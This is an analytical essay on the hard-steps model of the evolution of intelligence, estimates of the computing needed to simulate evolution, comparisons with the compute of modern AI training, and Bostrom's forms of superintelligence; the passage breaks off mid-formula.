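With *t* = 4.5 and *T* = 5.6 billion years, the results are:

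| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth did | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 billion years |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 billion years |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 billion years |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 billion years |

Hanson calculated a 21% chance for seven steps, and Shulman and Bostrom use this figure to argue that there were probably fewer than eight. It only weakly supports that limit, since outcomes with a 21% chance are common. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, Waltham found that up to 12 steps are compatible with the evidence at the usual 95% level. Watson (2008) gave four as a best guess. But a hundred hard steps would make Earth's early success almost impossible to explain.

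These estimates depend on how long Earth is forecast to stay habitable. Carter first thought that life had about another five billion years, which implied only one or two hard steps. When climate researchers cut this to about one billion, he raised his estimate to between four and eight. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, found that land plants might last another 1.8 billion years. As the Sun brightens, warmer rocks react faster with carbon dioxide and remove it from the air, which eventually starves plants. If this reaction is less sensitive to temperature than earlier researchers assumed, plants survive until the heat kills them. The average time left would then match two or three hard steps instead of four, and the figure for seven steps would fall from 22% to about 9%.

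Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to some cases in which a step's yearly chance of happening grows with time, and to histories in which evolution could have taken many branching paths.

Having fewer hard steps does not mean that intelligence is more likely to evolve. Two steps that each have one chance in 10<sup>500</sup> fit the timing exactly as well as two that each have one chance in ten. The argument does exclude a history in which evolution needed hundreds of flukes, for example a separate one for every improvement to the brain. That helps engineers, who would otherwise have had to find hundreds of rare inventions, but any remaining hard step could still be arbitrarily difficult.

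### Hard steps since the chimpanzee split

If the final hard step has only just happened, the earlier ones should lie scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. With seven hard steps in all, the chance that any of the other six falls in the 7.43 million years since the split from chimpanzees is about

6 × 7.43 million / 4.5 billion = 1%

So the human line has probably had at most one hard step since the split. Shulman extends this limit to the whole history of primates, but that claim is much less secure, because the same calculation over 70 million years gives 9%.

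The limit still allows for the possibility that worries engineers most, that the final development of the human brain was a single very hard step. Carter first proposed this development as one of two hard steps, and a single step of any difficulty fits the formula. The timing argument shows only that the difficulty was not spread over several separate breakthroughs. Shulman notes that if there was no hard step between simpler mammals and people, human-level machines might follow mouse-level ones with little warning.

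Even "at most one" depends on innovations being permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) allowed catastrophes to undo them. If a species that has completed one hard step will probably die out before completing the next, the rare species that succeed must have done so quickly, before a catastrophe struck. The interval between their steps then depends on how often catastrophes strike, not on how long the planet stays habitable.

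One model had six steps, each with an average wait of a thousand times Earth's habitable life. When frequent catastrophes could wipe out early life, the first steps happened almost together, and the history looked as if it contained only four. When complex life was more vulnerable than simple life, the steps came closer together towards the present. Evolutionary dead ends had a similar effect, because a lineage had to find the right path before it got stuck.

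For several hard steps to fit into the past 7 million years, something would have had to wipe out unfinished innovations every few million years. That seems quite possible for a small population of apes. Shulman and Bostrom had considered catastrophes and thought they posed only a modest problem, because histories with longer gaps between disasters also give hard steps more time to occur. Their reply works for rare global disasters, but less well for the extinction of a single vulnerable lineage. The limit of one recent hard step is therefore a reasonable first guess rather than a firm limit.

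### Estimating how rare intelligence is

Hanson's formula assumes the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps and estimated how hard they were. *A Lonely Universe*, an *Inference* commentary on their paper, compares this to giving crows puzzles of unknown difficulty and judging how hard each puzzle is by how quickly they solve it. In Earth's case, however, we see only a crow that solved every puzzle before time ran out.

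The researchers used four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They considered average waits for each step from 10<sup>−14</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years, and gave every factor of ten the same initial probability. They then updated these probabilities using the dates when the steps occurred, correcting for the fact that only successful planets have observers.

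| Steps in the model | Probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of success, before using the dates | The same, after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% |

Fast steps fit the dates badly, because complex cells appeared about two billion years after the first life. Slow steps fit equally well however slow they are, so the dates provide no evidence against success being extremely rare. The four-step version gives an 89% probability that the chance of success is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly one over the number of stars in the observable universe.

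These figures depend heavily on the longest average wait the researchers allowed. In the three-step model, a planet's chance of success would have a 50% probability of exceeding 10% only if they excluded average waits above about 6 billion years. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, because a step that needs many independent pieces to come together by chance can take almost any length of time. A small protein, for instance, has more than 10<sup>285</sup> possible shapes.

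But real proteins fold within seconds because selection has favoured sequences that are guided towards the right shape. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the example to argue that nothing similar guided chemistry before life began. That makes it reasonable to expect a very long wait for the origin of life. The argument is weaker for intelligence, which evolved in animals already under selection, unless language needed a combination of mutations that were each useless alone.

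Their result is also less discouraging for engineers than it looks. When they left out intelligence and modelled only life, complex cells and sex, the probability of a better than 1% chance was still just 0.6%. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare even if intelligence evolves easily once there are animals. Engineers don't need to create cells to build a computer, so the difficulty of those earlier steps would matter to them only if they wanted to repeat the whole of evolution from lifeless chemistry.

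Red dwarf stars offer a test of the model. They make up about three-quarters of all stars and can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable. With two hard steps, the chance of success rises with the square of the time available, so a planet orbiting a red dwarf should be about 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce observers. If we are typical observers, it is strange that we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something about red dwarfs, such as violent flares, makes their planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. If astronomers find that these planets are about as suitable as Earth, the case for hard steps will be much weaker.

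### Whether evolution was waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly and easily because he could see no reason why it would have been delayed on Earth. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that Earth scientists know of many possible reasons. Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and people need at least 53–59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently. Earth has reliably had that much only for the last 400 million years or so, which means humans could not have survived here for about 91% of the planet's history, however quickly brains might have evolved.

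In this alternative, there are no hard steps. Complex cells, animals and humans each appeared reasonably soon after conditions allowed, and humans came late because suitable conditions did. If conditions became suitable for humans 0.4 billion years ago and will remain so for another 1.1 billion years, we arrived about 27% of the way through that window. Under the timing formula, the chance of arriving this early is 27% if one hard step was needed after the window opened and 7% if two were, so the dates no longer suggest that several were needed.

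Defenders of hard steps also point out that the major changes seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that an event can be unique without being improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have left no room for others, as humans perhaps did, or may have changed the planet so that the event could not happen again. For example, early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which would destroy the chemistry that life began with.

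Other successes may have disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago, but until biologists discovered this, they had long thought that the step had happened only once. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

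Carter had anticipated the objection about oxygen. He argued that its rise was itself a consequence of life, and probably of a hard step. On this account, sexual reproduction allowed many new kinds of organism to evolve, and their buried remains kept carbon from recombining with oxygen, so oxygen took a long time to build up partly because sex took a long time to evolve. Mills and colleagues think that oxygen was bound to build up once bacteria had evolved the right kind of photosynthesis, but they accept that they have not refuted the hard-steps model. If the rise of oxygen was unlikely, hard steps in geology would replace hard steps in biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen and then for land animals. Fast steps became more plausible, but the probability that the chance of success is below one in a trillion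 was still more than 60%.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies to Mills and colleagues. He grants that any one of the major changes might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he thinks their account doesn't explain why the changes are about evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are similar to the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both patterns, which he would otherwise consider a remarkable coincidence.

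The spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps, with gaps that average 0.84 billion years and have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. In a single history with five hard steps, the standard deviation of the gaps should typically be about 85% of their mean, or 0.7 billion years. The candidates are more evenly spaced than the model predicts, perhaps because researchers who expected even spacing chose them. The similarity between the gaps and the time left is harder to dismiss, but it is a single comparison, and the match is less close if plants can survive another 1.8 billion years.

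Hanson's other objection concerns the apparent absence of aliens. He estimates that civilizations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If none of the steps that led to us was hard, something else must make such civilizations rare. Most planets might start out in a state they can never recover from, or almost every civilization might fail before it spreads. Mills and colleagues note that many of those who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have examined so little of the sky. Limited searching explains the lack of signals better than it explains the lack of civilizations large enough to be seen from far away.

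The dispute was still open in 2026. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), criticism by Mills and colleagues reduced the impact of Hanson's later work on expanding civilizations. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks, a pair close to the two hard steps Carter proposed in 1983.

If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the time intelligence took to evolve was due to slow changes in Earth's air and oceans, which engineers do not have to wait for. The premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve would also be more plausible. Mills and colleagues expect telescopes to test their view by showing whether Earth-like planets commonly develop oxygen-rich air. Finding that they do would suggest that life and photosynthesis evolve easily, but it would not show whether the step from clever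 animals to people is also easy. Astronomers would need to find signs of technology to show that.

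## Estimating the computing needed to repeat evolution

An engineer who repeated evolution in a computer would have to simulate an enormous number of brains, but would not have to wait billions of years for oxygen to build up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer this would take. They measured speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. A project's total computing is measured in FLOP, without the final S, where one FLOP is a single operation.

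### Rebuilding the estimate

A genetic algorithm has to produce variants and test how good each one is, and the testing usually takes most of the computing. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that testing an artificial brain means simulating how it develops, learns and thinks. They therefore started from their count of 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any one time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to simulate a billion seconds of activity in every neuron each second. That is as much work as simulating this many neurons at their natural speed:

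10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup>

The last input is the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail the engineer wants:

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Computer speed (FLOPS) | Total over one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 3×10<sup>41</sup> to 3×10<sup>42</sup> |
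| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3×10<sup>44</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4×10<sup>47</sup> |
| Detailed, dividing each neuron into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> | 4×10<sup>50</sup> to 4×10<sup>51</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS, and Bostrom repeated it in *Superintelligence*. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10<sup>34</sup>, a thousand times higher. To get 10<sup>31</sup>, each simulated neuron would have to use a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one operation every 17 minutes. They may have applied the reduction for abstract models, a factor of up to 1,000, to 1 FLOPS instead of 1,000.

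The correction strengthens their conclusion that even another century of progress at the then-current rate would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as fast. At that rate, reaching the published lower end would take 15 tenfold increases, or about 100 years, so the conclusion barely holds. Reaching the corrected lower end would take about 120 years, and reaching the upper end about 190.

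Later forecasters use totals, so the table also converts each speed to a total by multiplying it by the 3.15×10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year. Choosing one year doesn't affect the total, because a computer with ten years to finish could run at a tenth of the speed.

Shulman and Bostrom deliberately set some of the inputs high. Most insects have fewer neurons than they assumed, and nervous systems are less than a billion years old. If the average number of neurons were 20 times lower and the period were 600 million years, the total would fall by a factor of 33. That is a small change compared with the range of estimates for the computing needed to simulate one neuron, which vary by a factor of ten billion.

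### How much waste an engineer could remove

Bostrom's claim about selection affects this estimate because an engineer who selects only for intelligence might need far fewer trials than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the computing needed by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (each order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

An engineer could save computing by using shorter tests. A mouse that lives for two years lives for about 63 million seconds, so if a ten-minute test showed how well its brain worked, the engineer would reduce the simulated time by a factor of about 10<sup>5</sup>. The engineer could also stop producing mutations that always kill, or use the results of one mutation to predict those of similar ones, and could provide a series of gradually harder tests where evolution would get stuck.

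Five independent reductions in computing, each by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, would together reduce it by a factor of 10<sup>25</sup>. But reductions often overlap, since an engineer who has already shortened every test gains less by ending the failures early. A ten-minute test also won't measure human intelligence if that intelligence depends on years of learning from other people. And concentrating selection on intelligence may help only a little if the same genes affect other traits, as in the earlier example, where it raised the rate of improvement by 24%.

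The conclusion depends on how much computing engineers could save. If they saved 25 orders of magnitude from the lower end of the corrected range, they would need only 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPS, and a phone running at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPS could finish the job in about nine hours. That combination is almost certainly too optimistic, since researchers have run genetic algorithms for far longer without producing anything like a human mind, though they may have used the wrong tests. If engineers saved only five orders of magnitude from the upper end, they would need 10<sup>39</sup> FLOPS, which is 10<sup>23</sup> times the speed of the K computer.

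So Shulman and Bostrom did not claim that the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds. Its third premise, that computers will soon be fast enough, might hold only if the computing needed could be cut by as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and they had no basis for estimating how large the reduction would be. They turned to the argument from problem difficulty, which relies on engineers' ingenuity instead.

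### Bodies, surroundings and failed planets

Their estimate covers only nervous systems, but evolution also tested each brain in a body and a physical world. Simulating that world down to its smallest particles would take far more computing than is feasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but events there can't be sped up, so Shulman and Bostrom thought important steps might take robots millions of years.

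They thought the artificial world would not need to be extremely realistic. One built to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast instincts and sharp eyesight. This is plausible, but it assumes that the engineer knows which features of the world made intelligence useful, and biologists still disagree about that.

The estimate also covers only one planet, where evolution succeeded. If the chance of success in a repeat is *p*, the engineer should expect to need 1/*p* attempts. If *p* is one in a million, the lowest total rises from 3×10<sup>41</sup> to 3×10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. If *p* is one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, no conceivable computer would be enough. Only failures after the first nervous systems evolved count, because the engineer starts from neurons and can ignore planets where life never began.

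### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Her report compared the computing AI developers could afford with several "biological anchors", guesses about how much they would need. Most of these were based on the human brain. The highest, the evolution anchor, was an estimate of the computing done by all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans.

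*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra’s calculation. She assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, which implies 10<sup>4</sup> each. Over a billion years, this comes to about 3×10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, usually rounded to 10<sup>41</sup>.

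This equals the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is partly luck. They multiplied 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, about a tenth of them in insects, by 1 FLOPS each. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply 3×10<sup>23</sup> neurons at about 33 FLOPS each. If insects had as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom assumed and each neuron needed 33 FLOPS, insects would add three times as much computing as the nematodes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, nevertheless accepts that all animals other than nematodes add a negligible amount. The review gives the anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, which does not match Cotra's arithmetic.

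The evolution anchor made little difference to her main forecast, which put transformative AI at around 2052. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, this anchor alone did not give a 50% chance of transformative AI until about 2090, while every other anchor did so by 2060. People who used the evolution anchor mostly treated it as an upper bound, because developers could still repeat evolution if every cleverer method failed.

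Sempere objected that the evolution anchor might not be an upper bound, because it leaves out the animals' surroundings. This omission matters more for animals with smaller brains. If simulating a worm's body and the soil around it took 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPS, that would be 100,000 times the computing needed for its nervous system. The same 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPS would add almost nothing to the computing needed for a human brain, which Cotra put at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS. In the forum discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter replied that developers would never get anywhere near the evolution anchor, so its exact value mattered only to people who expected AI to take a very long time.

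Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. As *Moore's Law* summarizes his objection, we don't know how brains use computation or how the first human-level machines will use it, so we can't use one to estimate the other. Planes don't flap their wings, and telescopes form images as eyes do but on a very different scale. The objection is a strong reason not to treat the anchor as a prediction, but it is weaker against an upper bound, which requires only that evolution's method would work given enough computing.

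Cotra's forecast now looks about 20 years too late, mainly because she underestimated the growth of developers' effective computing, not because of the anchors. Effective computing counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it. Astral Codex Ten reports that she and a later forecaster expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is growth of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which improved by about 200%.

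### What the largest models use

Developers rarely publish how much computing they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, gives nearly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018.

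A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* shows that this is about what a large cluster could do. Roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS at low numerical precision, run for three months at 40% of their maximum speed:

200,000 × 2×10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds = 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

Where developers publish too little for such a calculation, Epoch sometimes infers training compute from a model's test scores. In Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when the researchers tried it on models whose computing they knew. Errors of that size hardly matter in a comparison with evolution:

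| | Total computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A human brain in its first 20 years, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS | 6×10<sup>23</sup> |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Evolution, lower end | 3×10<sup>41</sup> |
| Evolution, upper end | 4×10<sup>51</sup> |

Evolution used at least 300 trillion times as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This is much faster than Shulman and Bostrom expected computers to improve, because companies have also bought far more chips. If that growth continued, the largest training run would reach the low estimate for evolution in about 21 years.

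This growth almost certainly can't continue that long. Internazionale reports that the energy for training the largest models is doubling every year and that by 2030 it may be comparable to what New York uses now. After another 17 years of doubling, it would be about 130,000 times what New York uses now. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov expects slower growth, to 2.2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2031. Repeating evolution would still take more than a trillion times as much computing.

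A single training run leaves out much of the search for a good design. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies use large amounts of computing on experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run. Researchers' thinking is also part of the search. If 10,000 researchers worked for ten years and each brain performed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS day and night, they would add about 3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Even if experiments and researchers raised the total a hundredfold, it would still be trillions of times smaller than the lowest estimate for evolution.

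### How developers train a model

Developers don't breed language models. They start with a network whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which they first set at random. The network receives part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its error, or loss, on that token is

*L* = −log *p*

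Here *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 1%, the loss is 4.6, and if *p* is 50%, the loss is 0.7. The training program then works out how the loss would change if it slightly raised or lowered each parameter. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇*L*. The program moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − *η*∇*L*

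The number *η* sets the size of the step. This method, gradient descent, repeats the adjustment over trillions of tokens. Using a parameter takes about two operations per token, and finding its slope and adjusting it takes about four, so the total is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this formula. Nesov guesses that a leading model of 2026 uses 1.3 trillion parameters per token and takes 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, which implies about 170 trillion training tokens.

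Training a network takes far less computing than evolution, in large part because it uses the gradient. Mutations are random, and natural selection acts only on how well the whole organism does. In a network with *n* parameters, typically only 1/√*n* of the length of a small random change lies in the useful direction. With a trillion parameters, that is one millionth, so a gradient step reduces the loss roughly a million times as much as a typical helpful mutation of the same size, and takes only about three times as much computing as testing one mutation. That alone could account for five or six of the orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom hoped engineers might save. The comparison is rough, because evolution changes genes rather than individual connections in the brain, and it tests many mutations at once.

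Gradient descent also needs a measure of success that changes smoothly with each parameter, and predicting human text provides one. The text is also a vast record of what intelligent beings have already worked out, which evolution never had. A model that learns to predict a geometry textbook can learn the proofs without having to rediscover them.

After this first stage, called pre-training, developers train models further to improve their behaviour and their skill at tasks such as programming and mathematics. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful kinds more likely. This resembles selection more closely than pre-training does, since attempts vary and the better ones influence later ones. It also rewards problem-solving directly, as an engineer repeating evolution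 would want. But it starts from a network already trained on much of what people have written, and it works poorly if the first attempts almost never succeed.

### Does training resemble evolution or a childhood?

If training a model corresponds to a human childhood, the model used about 1,600 times as much computing as a brain does in 20 years. If training corresponds to evolution, developers did the same job with less than a trillionth of the computing. *Bio Anchors*, a review of Cotra's forecast, reports that Yudkowsky placed training somewhere between the two, with evolution standing for blind chance eventually finding good things and childhood for an efficient mind learning as much as it can from its experience.

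In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argued that the genome corresponds to the code programmers write to specify how a system learns, while training corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Repeating evolution would then mean searching automatically for a better learning algorithm, and every trial would require a full training run. If each run took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a search with only a billion trials would take 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. People who understand something about learning can write the algorithm with far fewer trials, so Byrnes expected them to do that instead.

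The human genome's limited capacity supports him. It can hold 6 billion bits, while the 10 trillion total parameters in Nesov's 2026 model, at four bits each, hold nearly 7,000 times as much. The genome is therefore far too small to store the kind of detailed knowledge that training puts into a network. It can only specify how a brain grows and learns, along with some instincts.

Quintin Pope describes another difference between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Selection changes the genome once a generation, and in between a person's brain spends hundreds of millions of seconds learning. Most of what it learns is lost at death unless culture preserves it. Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to people starting to preserve much more of what they learned. In AI training, learning isn't repeatedly lost this way, because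 every adjustment remains in the network and developers can copy the result.

Comparing pre-training with evolution still has some merit. A child is born with a brain that evolution has already prepared for learning, whereas pre-training starts from random parameters. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, slightly more than a millionth of the number of tokens in Nesov's model. Pre-training might need so much text partly because it has to produce the ability to learn as well as knowledge. Trained models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation without changing their parameters, which looks more like learning within a lifetime.

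Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this case in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called pre-training a crude but practical version of evolution, though he thinks it produces a different kind of mind. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, from the same month, he compares language models to ghosts because they are distilled from human writing, while animals come from a struggle to survive.

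Two other researchers disagree with the comparison. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, as animals do. He thinks understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel that pre-training differs significantly from both evolution and childhood. He argued that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving but had little time to prepare them for mathematics or programming, which people still learn from much less data than models do. He takes this as a sign that humans have a better general method of learning.

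Sutskever's argument makes it harder to explain all of a child's efficiency as stored knowledge from evolution. If he is right, evolution found a better learning algorithm than engineers have so far, and engineers have compensated by using more data. On the evidence so far, training is closest to learning within a lifetime in how it stores knowledge, but it also does some of what evolution did for the child. Engineers therefore can't rely on any single biological total to estimate how much computing they will need.

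### Whether AI has confirmed Bostrom's premise

The argument assumed that computers would soon match the optimization power of the natural selection that produced human intelligence, but AI has progressed without this. The largest training runs use at least 14 orders of magnitude less computing than the estimates for repeating evolution. Engineers use a different search method, not a more efficient version of natural selection, and they train AI on the work of human minds that had already evolved.

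Even so, their success is good evidence for the broader claim that engineers can do better than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom's guess about savings also looks less extreme than it did in 2012. If a model with human-level abilities in virtually every task takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the saving over evolution is between 14 and 25 orders of magnitude. Current models still fall short of that standard in some tasks, so the eventual saving could be smaller, but even if developers needed a thousand times as much computing, it would be at least 11 orders of magnitude.

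It is impossible to say how much of this progress is explained by Bostrom's claim that only a "small portion" of natural selection was for intelligence. Training puts no effort into immune systems or digestion, as he proposed. But it also benefits from gradients and human text, and both would help even if all natural selection had been for intelligence. The progress therefore doesn't show that his claim about selection was correct.

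Both sides were partly right in Moravec's old dispute with his critic over whether machines lacked power or ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective computing has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, which combines a 3.6-fold increase in computing with a 3-fold increase in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 54% of this growth and better algorithms for 46%.

Progress in AI also bears on whether intelligence was hard to evolve. On the hard hypothesis, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and no smooth path of small improvements leads to them. Yet a fairly simple training method has produced steadily more capable systems as developers have given it more computing and data. Observation selection doesn't distort this evidence in the way it distorts the evidence from our own origins, because we would be here to observe the result even if AI engineers had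 failed, but not if our ancestors had never evolved intelligence.

However, the path may be smooth only because people already exist to write the text, in which case it reveals little about how hard it was for intelligence to arise the first time. A better test would be to train a system without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for chess, shogi and Go in 2017, learning from the rules alone by playing against itself. Those games have a clear winner and exact rules that a computer can simulate easily. For general intelligence, engineers would need a much richer simulated world and some way to score success in it. That would bring back the computing needed to simulate an environment, which the original estimate left out.

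## Drawing conclusions about the range of possible minds

Bostrom thinks minds much more intelligent than ours are possible, and he bases part of his case on how human intelligence evolved. If humans were instead close to the best minds possible, machines might match human experts and then stop improving, whatever route engineers took to build them.

### From human origins to higher intelligence

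The inference has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured intelligence only where it brought in more offspring than it cost, and often it did not.
2. One lineage reached the minimum that a technological civilization requires, and from then on its knowledge grew much faster than its genes could change.
3. Brains stopped growing because of energy, long childhoods and slow connections, which limit machines much less.
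4. Human intelligence is therefore probably not close to the highest possible.

Step 3 has the best support. Nobody knows how strongly selection acted on intelligence in human ancestors, and the long delay before farming counts against step 2. But if a bigger brain stopped being worthwhile because of the food it needed, human brain size reflects that need for food rather than a limit on thinking. Machines don't have that constraint. The brain uses 407 megajoules a year, or about 13 watts. A cluster of 200,000 chips, at roughly 700 watts per chip, uses 140 million watts, about ten million times as much.

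However, nobody knows how much intelligence a given number of watts can produce, so these steps don't show how much room there is for greater intelligence. The room for improvement probably differs from task to task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no greater mind could do better. In weather forecasting, small errors grow. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as accurately extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Mathematics has no known limit of this kind.

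The four steps also don't cover the rate of progress or a mind's goals, so predicting how soon anyone could build a more intelligent mind, or what it would want, requires separate arguments.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to his book, illustrates them with examples. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. At 10,000 times human speed, ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds, and a four-year doctorate would take about three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and adding more minds or organizing them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that no chimpanzee can.

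Each form suits different work. A person who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people looking for it separately will be only slightly quicker than one. Collectives do best when they can split a task into parts.

Even then, adding members may bring little. One participant in the reading group used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The size of the fall is doubtful because such lists favour famous discoveries. The participant blamed poor organization for the fall. Others replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems, and a researcher who had worked on graphene said each experiment in the field had to be harder than the last.

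Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. This depends on the mind one starts with. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would presumably still not invent algebra. A faster human mind could design a qualitatively better one only if humans could work out the design given enough time. People's record of invention makes that plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

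### Neurons at 200 Hz and processors at 2 GHz

To show how much faster machines could be, Bostrom compares their parts with those of the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while the clock of an ordinary processor ticks about 2 billion times a second (2 GHz):

2×10<sup>9</sup> / 200 = 10<sup>7</sup>

Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 120 metres a second, and light travels about 2.5 million times as fast. Such differences in speed matter most when each step of a task depends on the one before. In a tenth of a second, a chain of neurons can fire about 20 times in succession, while a processor can take 200 million successive steps.

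A machine would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a brain. A neuron combines thousands of incoming signals before it fires, whereas a single tick of a chip's clock may complete only part of a simple sum. The brain's neurons also all work at the same time. By Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS for a human brain, one Nvidia H100 chip has only about twice the computing power of a brain.

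Much work also includes waiting. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a program can run no faster than its slowest parts allow. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

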